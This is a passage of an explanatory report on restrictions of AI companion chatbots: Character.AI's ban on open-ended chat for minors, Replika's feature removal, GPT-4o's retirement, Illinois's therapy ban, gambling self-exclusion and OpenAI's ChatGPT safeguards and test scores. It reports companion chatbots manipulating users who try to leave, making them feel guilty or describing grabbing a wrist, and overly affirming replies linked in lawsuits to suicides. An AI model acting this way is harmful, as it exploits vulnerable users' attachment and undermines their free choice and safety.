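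### What young people used the characters for

In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied 4,172 people on Character.AI's official Discord server, where users discuss the product. Half were aged 13 to 17, and 59% had created their own characters. The researchers sorted users' reasons for using the site into managing emotions, experimenting creatively and working out who they were. Some characters soothed their users, while others narrated stories or played tricks.

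These were the site's keenest users, so their age range is weak evidence about its users as a whole. But the study shows that chat served several purposes, and the limit affected some more than others. A teenager who enjoyed building fantasy worlds can still do some of that in Stories, but one who used a character to calm down at night has lost more.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* covers a wider range of apps, including Replika, ChatGPT and Janitor AI. The researchers collected posts from 260 Reddit communities, filtered them by keyword and used a language model to pick out those probably written by teenagers. That left 3,930 posts with usable quotations. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found.

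Some users described benefits that would be hard to replace with a story. One found practising romantic conversations gave them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Others described dependence. One gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack when they woke up and found the site was down.

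The researchers counted 1,553 posts about chatbots as an always-available source of support and 1,730 about the harms of relying on them, such as guilt, trouble at school and loss of control. Some posts appear in both groups. The researchers had searched for words linked to attachment and distress, so these counts can't show how common either experience is among ordinary users.

Users' reactions to age limits suggest that some young people would accept a narrower limit. One user, as noted, recommended sensible limits and a block on sexual material. Another wrote that many teenagers used these apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard times, and not mainly for sex. Users who had lost a means of coping also stressed the need for alternatives and time to adjust. But people who post about losing an app are likely to miss it more than those who just closed it.

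### What parents notice

Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, compared what parents and teenagers posted on Reddit about young people's use of AI companions. The posts came from two general forums for teenagers and six for parents, and were written between January 2023 and July 2026. Because these were not forums for chatbot fans, the sample includes casual users and sceptics. The table shows how often each group raised each subject.

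| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums (1,489 posts) | Parents' forums (139 posts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romantic or sexual interaction | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

The figures for parents come from few posts (5% is about seven), and parents probably post most often when something has alarmed them. Still, a sevenfold difference over sexual content is hard to attribute to chance. Berkane and colleagues think the difference depends on what a parent can see. A parent may notice a child chatting until 2 a.m. or find an explicit message in the log, but a child's complaint about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation.

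If they are right, parents will tend to notice the harms a limit removes and miss the support it takes away. A parent whose daughter stops using Character.AI may see only that she is going to bed earlier. The reports that Character.AI planned for parents would not have helped much, because a list of characters and hours doesn't show why a child was talking to them. Many parents preferred measures with the same weakness. Thirty-nine percent of the parents' posts described restricting use and 37% described supervising it, but only 3% described using the chatbot with the child.

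### Did teenagers move to other apps?

Teenagers who lost open-ended chat on Character.AI could try Talkie, PolyBuzz, Chai or Janitor AI, which also offer AI characters. The law firm CMS reports in *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) that several smaller developers set up services to attract these teenagers and advertised them on social media. It says such services are quick to build, cheap to run and generally far less safe. If they are less safe, h(m), the harm rate among those who switch, would be higher than the rate on Character.AI. But CMS gives no user numbers and names none of the services.

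Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) also warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and points to the popularity of romantic and sexual role-play apps. Popularity alone doesn't show that anyone moved, because teenagers may have used these apps before November 2025 or alongside Character.AI.

Counts of downloads or visits before and after the limit could help show whether minors moved to rival apps, but no such figures for those apps appear to be public. If a tenth of the roughly 2 million declared minors moved to a single small app, it would gain 200,000 users. That could transform the app but still be hard to see in Character.AI's traffic, which was about 184 million visits a month when the limit began, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*.

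It is hard to tell from Character.AI's own numbers how many teenagers left. SiliconANGLE wrote that the change would cause about 10% of users to leave, but this was a prediction based on the ages users had declared. A year later, the states' notice still cited more than 20 million monthly users. That might mean that few teenagers left, that adults replaced them, or that the states were repeating an old figure.

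Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* recounts that the Wall Street Journal found Reddit posts from teenagers grieving the loss of their chatbots, including one who had cried for days. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a 13-year-old who said she was losing her memories with the characters. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were not available. These accounts show that some teenagers felt the loss keenly, but they do not show how many did or for how long.

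Nobody seems to have published data on the outcomes that matter most: whether the teenagers who lost access to open-ended chat slept better, saw more of their friends, sought help from adults, harmed themselves more or less often, or opened adult accounts.

### The company's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the site, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it called an improvement. It partly blamed its legal costs, but also described a business that would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The accounts don't show that the age limit caused the bankruptcy, or that companies can't afford to protect children.

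The bankruptcy shows how fragile a voluntary limit is. The states warned that a buyer could reverse it, and asked that any buyer restrict minors' open-ended chats and use age checks that do not rely only on a typed birth date. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid emerged. Users of all ages would then lose their characters.

Teenagers' old conversations could also be sold. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that the company can transfer the records without asking users again. The states want all users to have a chance to delete their data first. This matters especially to excluded teenagers, because some may have confided in a character about their mental health and then stopped checking an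 account they could no longer use for chat.

### A needed stop or an abrupt withdrawal

Supporters saw the limit as overdue. Common Sense Media had already advised against anyone under 18 using Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, called the decision a big step and said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. By then the company had spent a year on safeguards, but reporters could still easily find dangerous characters.

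Those failures are good evidence against Character.AI's safeguards but weaker evidence against safeguards in general. The company had weak age checks and millions of characters written by users. A company with a few characters of its own design might do much better. Character.AI also argued that open-ended chat may be harmful even with perfect filters. That argument does not depend on how good the company's own filters were, but no published data supported it, and it applies to lonely adults as well.

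Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia and other plaintiffs, welcomed the change as a "good first step" but objected that it left in place the features that make people emotionally dependent, including people over 18. She also said the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had come to depend on its characters. She criticised mainly how the company withdrew the product from teenagers, and was not asking for them to keep it as it was.

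The teenagers' distress doesn't show whether losing the chat harmed them. Someone who gives up a thing they depend on may feel dreadful for two weeks and be better off after two months. Either side could cite the user who had a panic attack during an outage, because the dependence that makes losing access dangerous is also a reason to end that access.

On the day of the announcement, the company could have closed open-ended chat to new users under 18, who had no companion to lose. It could have given those already attached several months, lowered their daily limit in steps and offered them contact with a counsellor. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* similarly recommends technical and emotional support for people leaving a companion.

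The main objection to a slower exit is that the most attached teenagers would have kept talking to characters whose safeguards had repeatedly failed. The company could have reduced that risk by limiting those teenagers to characters it had checked itself. That would have taken staff and money, and Character.AI was already spending far more than it earned.

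## Adults at risk: withdrawn companions, therapy bans and gambling self-exclusion

Character.AI's age limit left adults with the same characters as before, and no minimum age can protect an adult who has psychosis or who stays up all night with a companion. Other limits have affected adults, as companies have changed or withdrawn companions and Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy. Gambling self-exclusion offers another model, in which people ask to be shut out.

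When Replika and OpenAI changed their chatbots, some adults reacted as though someone had died, even though they could still log in. Changing how a chatbot behaves in order to protect users can therefore cause some of the distress that people usually blame on bans. People who need gambling self-exclusion registers do sign up for them, but many gamble anyway.

### When Replika turned cold

Replika is a companion app whose users can pay to make the chatbot a romantic partner or spouse. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. In response, it tightened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for all users worldwide, including adults, without warning.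 Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023. Before the update, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, there were 60 positive and 141 negative. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems, which the researchers identified by phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Because people were also posting four times as often, such posts went from one every eight days to more than two a day.

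The season doesn't explain the change in tone, because nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022. A later Replika update had no such effect. But an increase from 4 posts to 63 doesn't measure how many people became ill. Users also had money at stake, and 321 posts after the change mentioned refunds. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

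Surveys by the same team help explain the reaction. In one, 101 Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. In another, 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things. Replika scored 64 out of 100, below a pet (75) but above a favourite brand (47). Both groups came from the app's online communities, so they were probably more attached than most users.

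Seven weeks after the change, Replika let people who had joined before February 2023 go back to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy on 320 users of various companion apps, who imagined an update that made their companion cold towards them. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100 without the option to revert and 39 with it. It averaged 8 among people who imagined no change and no option to revert. The option reduced mourning over the imagined change, but most of it remained.

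The model in the first section left out this loss, assuming that safeguards reduce harm from 10 to 4 without harming users. If a tenth of users experience the safeguard as a loss, and this adds harm at a rate of 10 among them, the total rises to 5. That is slightly worse than the 4.6 left by an access limit that few people evade and that takes support away from people who quit. These numbers are also invented, and a loss that fades within weeks would add much less harm over a year.

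### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. After protests, the company restored access for paying users within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date.

OpenAI had safety reasons for wanting people to stop using GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that the company presented reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It attributes the model's retirement to these concerns, but OpenAI (2026) gave other reasons, saying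 that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it understates demand if the total includes people on free accounts who could not choose the model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user had named a companion Rui and felt it was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few active people could have shaped the results.

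Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Of the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. Both studies searched for a protest hashtag, so they missed people who preferred GPT-5 or quietly moved elsewhere. Similar reactions appeared in Japan, where one person quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning over losing "a friend of my heart".

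Users described the newer models as cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that the newer ones are less empathetic. Even if they are just as empathetic, they may not console someone who misses a particular companion.

The change to Replika still provoked the stronger reaction. In a comparison of Reddit posts summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), Replika's users expressed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than users who lost GPT-4o. In both cases, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show such signs. This suggests that the same safeguard will harm companion users more than people who mainly want help with practical tasks.

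Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to keep GPT-4o by building their own versions through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use its models directly. OpenAI kept GPT-4o there, but Wu records that four days after the retirement it removed the version that had matched ChatGPT's and left only older ones. People who moved to the API may also have lost ChatGPT's safeguards, such as the system that passes emotional conversations to a different model. If so, the retirement left some of the most attached users with less protection than before.

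### Does it matter how a company makes the change?

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, with 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company altered or ended people's existing relationships with a chatbot. Companies made half of these changes for safety or regulatory reasons. In five cases, the companion remained available but the company narrowed what users could say or do with it, as many behaviour-level safeguards do. The researchers judged that all five changes had cut off something that sustained the relationship.

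For 19 of the cases, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software labelled each one for signs of anxiety, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, among other things. They then fitted a model of this form:

η(i,t) = α(i) + β(i)·t + controls(i,t) + D·[θ(i) + ψ(i)·t]

Here η(i,t) is the log-odds that a post in case i shows, for example, loneliness on day t, counted from the change. The terms α(i) and β(i) are the level and trend before the change. D is 0 before the change and 1 after it, so θ(i) is the sudden jump and ψ(i) is the change in the daily trend. The controls come from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which would reflect events that affected everyone.

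On average, the odds of a post showing anxiety rose by 10% at the change, and the odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%. The second estimate is uncertain, ranging from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The next table compares the results for cases with and without a given feature.

| Feature of the change | Difference in odds at the start | Difference in daily trend afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cut off part of the relationship | Suicidal expression +46%, loneliness +35%, stress +12%, depression +10% | Anxiety −2.5%, depression −1.4%, stress −0.9% |
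| The company offered no help with the transition | Loneliness +49%, depression +8% | Loneliness −3.8%, depression −1.2% |
| The company gave no adequate notice | None detected | Depression +1.4% |
| It affected an especially vulnerable group | None detected | None detected |

Help with the transition could mean a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version, a farewell conversation or mental health resources. Companies offered such help in only 8 of the 30 cases. Where they offered none, the additional loneliness would disappear after about ten days if the estimated trend held. That might mean people recovered, or the loneliest stopped posting.

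These estimates probably overstate the effect of a typical update, because a change that left the companion available entered the study only if users had visibly objected to it. With 19 cases, the study also can't separate the effects of the features very well. Its finding of no difference for vulnerable groups is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The evidence on advance notice is mixed. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ended people's conversations with an AI companion either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who had felt most connected. But the experiment had only 26 participants, and losing a companion introduced for a study is very different from losing one after a year. In Wu's data, posts about GPT-4o peaked around its February retirement, despite the two weeks' notice. The August removal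 had come without such notice, but OpenAI reversed it within days, so comparing the two is weak evidence about the value of a warning.

None of these studies tested a gradual reduction, such as a daily limit that falls each week. So far, the evidence for practical help and a way to return is stronger than the evidence for any particular timetable. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analyses discussions in five Reddit communities, reports that no major platform has deliberately designed such an ending. It recommends endings that steer people towards human relationships.

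Losing a companion chatbot may be painful and still leave someone better off. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and some may have turned to the chatbot because they were already becoming more isolated. But if companionship does reduce wellbeing over a year, a study that ends 14 days after a companion is withdrawn will record the distress and miss the later benefit.

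### Illinois bars AI from therapy

Illinois limits what AI may do for people of any age. The General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which became law in August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it, and this explicitly includes therapy through AI. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, but users face no penalty.

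Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, and they need the client's written consent if AI assists with a recorded session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions or make treatment decisions on its own.

The law defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". This clearly covers an app that calls itself an AI therapist, but it is less clear whether it covers a general-purpose chatbot. The law exempts self-help and educational material that does not purport to be therapy, so ChatGPT can presumably explain what cognitive behavioural therapy is. If ChatGPT talks a user who describes a panic attack through a breathing exercise, it is arguably improving their mental health. But OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as therapy, and a regulator would find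 it much easier to pursue companies that advertise treatment.

On this reading, the law mostly restricts how companies present their products. It would not affect the general-purpose tools that most young people in the Jed Foundation's survey used for their mental health. It could also push people from a chatbot that clinicians helped to design towards one designed without them. A therapist in Chicago is not allowed to give a client a supervised chatbot to talk to between sessions, but the client can still confide in ChatGPT without supervision.

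Supporters answer that a person who believes they are getting therapy may stop looking for it, and that patients can hold a licensed therapist responsible. A representative of the social workers' association called the law a win for "public protection and professional integrity" in a press release from IDFPR (2025), the state agency that enforces it. The association's members also benefit when the state keeps out a cheap competitor, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

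The GUARD Act's ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals would not restrict the conversation itself, so users would lose less than under a ban on the service.

The Illinois law does not require the state to measure its effects. To estimate them, researchers would need to know how many people in Illinois used therapy apps before the law, and whether those people then found a therapist, switched to a general-purpose chatbot or went without help. They could compare Illinois with similar states without such a law.

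### Gamblers who bar themselves

Gambling self-exclusion lets people restrict their own access. Someone who bars themselves from one betting site can use another, so several countries now run registers that cover many operators. Britain has GAMSTOP for online gambling. Sweden's Spelpaus ("gambling break"), introduced in January 2019, covers nearly all licensed gambling, online and in person. As *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* explains, people choose a break of one, three, six or twelve months, which ends automatically unless they extend it.

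Nearly 20,000 people enrolled in Sweden's national gambling self-exclusion register in its first month, and more than 41,000 had enrolled by September 2019, according to *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?*. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) reports a May 2020 survey of 997 Swedes who had gambled online in the past year, 7% of whom had excluded themselves at some point. The register seems to reach the people it is meant for, since 80% of those who had enrolled in *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden* were problem gamblers. The age checks on pornography, by contrast, seemed to work least well on the heaviest users.

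Many people on the register keep gambling. The same longitudinal study found that 61% of self-excluded participants reported gambling at follow-up, though some of them may have bought lottery tickets that the register doesn't cover, or gambled after their break ended. The study also cites a narrower figure from another study, in which 38% of self-excluded people had gambled despite the exclusion, often at online casinos.

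If 38% kept gambling as before on unlicensed sites and everyone else stopped, the register would still reduce harm as long as those sites were less than about 2.6 times as harmful as licensed ones. Unlicensed sites could be more harmful because they operate outside Swedish rules, but the studies don't measure the difference.

They also do not establish how much of any improvement the register causes. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, a Swiss study, notes that reviews have found less gambling among people who exclude themselves. But people tend to enrol once they have decided to stop, often after heavy losses, and some would have cut down without a register. To separate the register's effect from that of their determination, researchers would need to compare them with equally determined gamblers who had no register to join.

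Unlicensed sites are the main gap in self-exclusion. Patients in *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* most often got round Spelpaus by using them. The study describes efforts to block payments to these sites, but says that blocking the sites themselves would raise free-speech objections. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites an estimate that about a third of all gambling in Norway takes place outside the regulated market.

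The patients who gambled despite Spelpaus were more likely to have other psychiatric conditions than those who abstained. A chatbot register might have the same weakness, since adults with a mental illness are among those who would most need it.

### Could people bar themselves from chatbots?

Some users want help leaving a companion. *Frictionless Love* searches users' posts for signs of addiction, including repeated failed attempts to quit. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account. A self-exclusion register would let such people make the decision to quit once instead of repeatedly.

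A self-exclusion register for chatbots would also be much harder to run than Spelpaus. Sweden can require every licensed gambling company to check its customers against the register, but chatbot companies need no comparable licence, and ChatGPT works without an account. To keep out the few people who had enrolled, every company would have to identify all its users. The register would also be a sensitive list of people who consider themselves dependent on a chatbot. An app store or phone could instead store the person's choice and send a signal to each chatbot, as California allows for age. That would expose less information, but the person could get around the block by switching to another device.

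Competing companies would also have to agree on what a self-exclusion register covers. A gambler can do without every casino, but someone who wants to stop talking to an AI girlfriend may still need a chatbot for work, and few people will enrol in a register that blocks both. A more practical version would let users block companion characters and romantic role-play across the major chatbots while keeping crisis support available. Each company would then need to recognise when an ordinary conversation had turned into companionship, which is harder than recognising a bet.

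Even without a register, a single company could let users close a companion for six months and make that decision hard to reverse. Gambling researchers would expect people to switch to other products, and some users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, did try to recreate their companions on other platforms. But roulette wheels are interchangeable, whereas many GPT-4o users felt that no other model could replace theirs. Self-exclusion from a single product might therefore work better for companions than for casinos.

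Companies would also have to stop their products from discouraging users who want to leave. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. Some companions made users feel guilty, and one described grabbing the user's wrist. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) recommends that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. Such a rule would need no identity checks and would help people who never enrol in a self-exclusion scheme.

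### When may anyone restrict a competent adult?

Many GPT-4o users objected to losing the ability to choose as well as the model itself. Lai quotes one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and another who compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also made claims about rights, compared with 15% of posts that described the loss of choice only indirectly or not at all. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement, it also endorsed the principle of "treating adults like adults".

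A company can reply that it owes nobody a particular product and that keeping an old model running costs money. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet tool, but less convincing if the company profited from making people feel attached. Lai argues that companies which cultivate companion-like personas also take on obligations for how those relationships end. This supports giving people notice and help, but it doesn't mean a company must keep offering a model it believes is dangerous.

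A state ban needs a stronger justification, because the user can't turn to another lawful supplier. Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes with choices that are uninformed, manipulated or made by someone who can't think clearly, from hard paternalism, which overrides a competent person's informed choice for their own good. Much of the case for restricting adults relies on soft paternalism. A man who believes his chatbot is a captive wife has not made an informed choice to keep talking to it, and a woman whose companion chatbot pleads with her to stay whenever she says goodnight is not choosing freely.

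Opponents can accept both examples and still reject a ban. If manipulation undermines the user's choice, the law can prohibit the manipulation and leave the companion available. A psychotic episode may last for weeks, but a ban would apply to everyone permanently. Grief over a chatbot does not prove that someone is incompetent, since competent people grieve for pets.

They can also point to benefits. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger did, although the relief did not build up over a week of daily use. In another study he cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, but supporters of a ban would have to justify taking that help away.

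The hardest case is a competent adult who knows the risks, prefers an AI companion to other people and is slowly becoming worse off. Better data could show how common such people are, but not whether a state may overrule them. Self-exclusion avoids much of this dispute because the person chooses the limit, even if they later want it lifted.

Some gambling programmes also exclude people who never asked to be excluded, after a casino or a relative has noticed heavy losses. Applying this to chatbots would be a more serious intrusion. A casino can measure losses, but a chatbot company would have to judge someone's state of mind from private conversations, and might then shut them out of the only place where they talk about how they feel.

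## ChatGPT: changing how the model answers people at risk

OpenAI has mostly let at-risk users keep using ChatGPT and changed the replies they get. In October 2025 it reported that an updated model gave poor replies 65% to 80% less often in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Outsiders have tested little of this, and no published study appears to link any of ChatGPT's safeguards to fewer suicide attempts, fewer psychotic episodes or less dependence.

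### From a written policy to a reply

OpenAI begins with the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company turns that policy into detailed guides that describe good and bad replies to people in distress. For instance, when a user seems delusional, the model should show empathy without affirming unfounded beliefs.

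OpenAI then trains the model to follow the guides through post-training, in which developers adjust an existing model to make it more likely to produce replies that score well. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating different models' replies or advising on the approach. The company measures the results and repeats the process where the model still falls short.

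In one of OpenAI's examples of an intended response, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model replies that it takes his fear seriously, but that no aircraft can do this. It leads him through a breathing exercise, suggests that he talk to a friend or a doctor, and gives him the crisis line number, 988.

Separate software looks for signs of acute distress. When it finds them, it can pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models apply safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

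Some dangers become clear only over several conversations, so OpenAI also gives the model "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help with an eating disorder or a growing delusion. They may also conflict with New York's new law, which bars chatbots from using a minor's health information from an earlier session and has no exception for safety. OpenAI might have to turn them off for teenagers there.

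The teenage version adds stricter rules. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, which since August have included eating disorders. Parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI may involve the police in rare cases of acute distress, CBS News reports in *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*.

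| Safeguard | Who gets it | What has to go right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained replies and crisis referrals | Everyone | The model recognises the danger |
| Transfer to a reasoning model | Users in acute distress | Software detects the distress |
| Safety summaries | Users who have shown signs of self-harm or violence | The earlier signs were clear enough to record |
| Break reminders | People in long sessions | The user takes the break |
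| Teenage version | Users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI judges to be under 18 | OpenAI gets the age right |
| Alerts to parents | Teenagers with a linked parent account | Software detects the danger and the alert arrives in time |

The top four rows apply to adults as well as teenagers.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, along with results for the model it had updated that month.

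| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good replies in automated tests, before and after | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

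The 0.15% for suicide counts only users with explicit signs of planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so the percentages amount to about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

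OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot. Suppose software catches 90% of users with suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (these rates are invented). Among a million users, 1,500 show such intent. The software flags 1,350 of them and 9,985 other people, so only about one flagged user in eight has suicidal intent. Counting flags would put the share of users with suicidal intent at 1.1% instead of 0.15%.

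A company should consider this same arithmetic when deciding how to respond to a flag. Sending a helpline number to thousands of people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes could do a great deal.

The reported 65% fall in poor replies is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

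Clinicians also found less improvement than the automated tests did. For psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found 39% fewer poor replies. Part of the gap may come from different baselines, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. But OpenAI trained the model to follow the same guides that the grading software applies, so the software may give high scores to replies that follow the guides but suit the patient less well. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

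OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports one result that is especially relevant in light of the studies of means restriction. In hard cases about instructions for self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. About one reply in nine still broke the company's policy.

### Newer scores and the problem of long conversations

OpenAI now includes similar tests in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on 6 August, gives the company's first scores for replies to under-18s. It also reports simulated long conversations, in which a program plays a distressed user, adapts to each reply and tries to provoke a bad one. The table compares two ChatGPT models from that summer by the percentage of replies that followed OpenAI's policies.

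| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-18s: self-harm | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Under-18s: emotional reliance | 93.7 | 92.1 |
| Under-18s: eating disorders | 63.5 | 80.8 |
| Under-18s: age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5 | 86.5 |
| Long conversations: mental health | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Long conversations: emotional reliance | 98.9 | 96.1 |
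| Long conversations: self-harm | 96.7 | 90.1 |

These tests show where ChatGPT is weakest, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI built them around cases that earlier models had handled badly. In August, nearly one in five replies to difficult cases involving teenagers and eating disorders still broke the rules.

The under-18 tests may also be small. OpenAI says it found no statistically significant differences between the new and older models. If that includes the 17-point gain on eating disorders, that test probably contained about 50 conversations or fewer. A change of one or two points therefore gives parents little reason to think a model has improved or worsened.

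The fall in the self-harm score for long conversations was statistically significant, and it matters because people in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours. Adam Raine spent four hours a day on ChatGPT in the weeks before his death, according to The Observer. A score of 90.1% means that about one reply in ten broke the rules. If failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have a 65% chance of containing at least one bad reply, compared with 29% for the June model. In practice, failures probably cluster, because a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes. The bad replies would then be concentrated in fewer conversations, with more in each.

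THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer. In October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The August 2026 result shows that a new model can lose some of this progress.

When OpenAI tried the August model on real users, however, it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm. One explanation is that the simulated user is much more persistent than most people. OpenAI describes its offline tests as close to a worst case, and it often starts them with bad replies from older models. Another possible explanation is that real-world trials can miss an increase in rare failures. About 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so 10 million messages would include about 5,000 that do.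 If 1% of those got a bad reply, there would be 50 bad replies, and a rise to 60 could easily be chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories and in all three kinds of simulated long conversation. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month, also improved in all six under-18 categories, but neither it nor the even cheaper GPT-6 Luna changed significantly in long conversations. How well a person is protected in a long crisis conversation may therefore depend on which model they are using.

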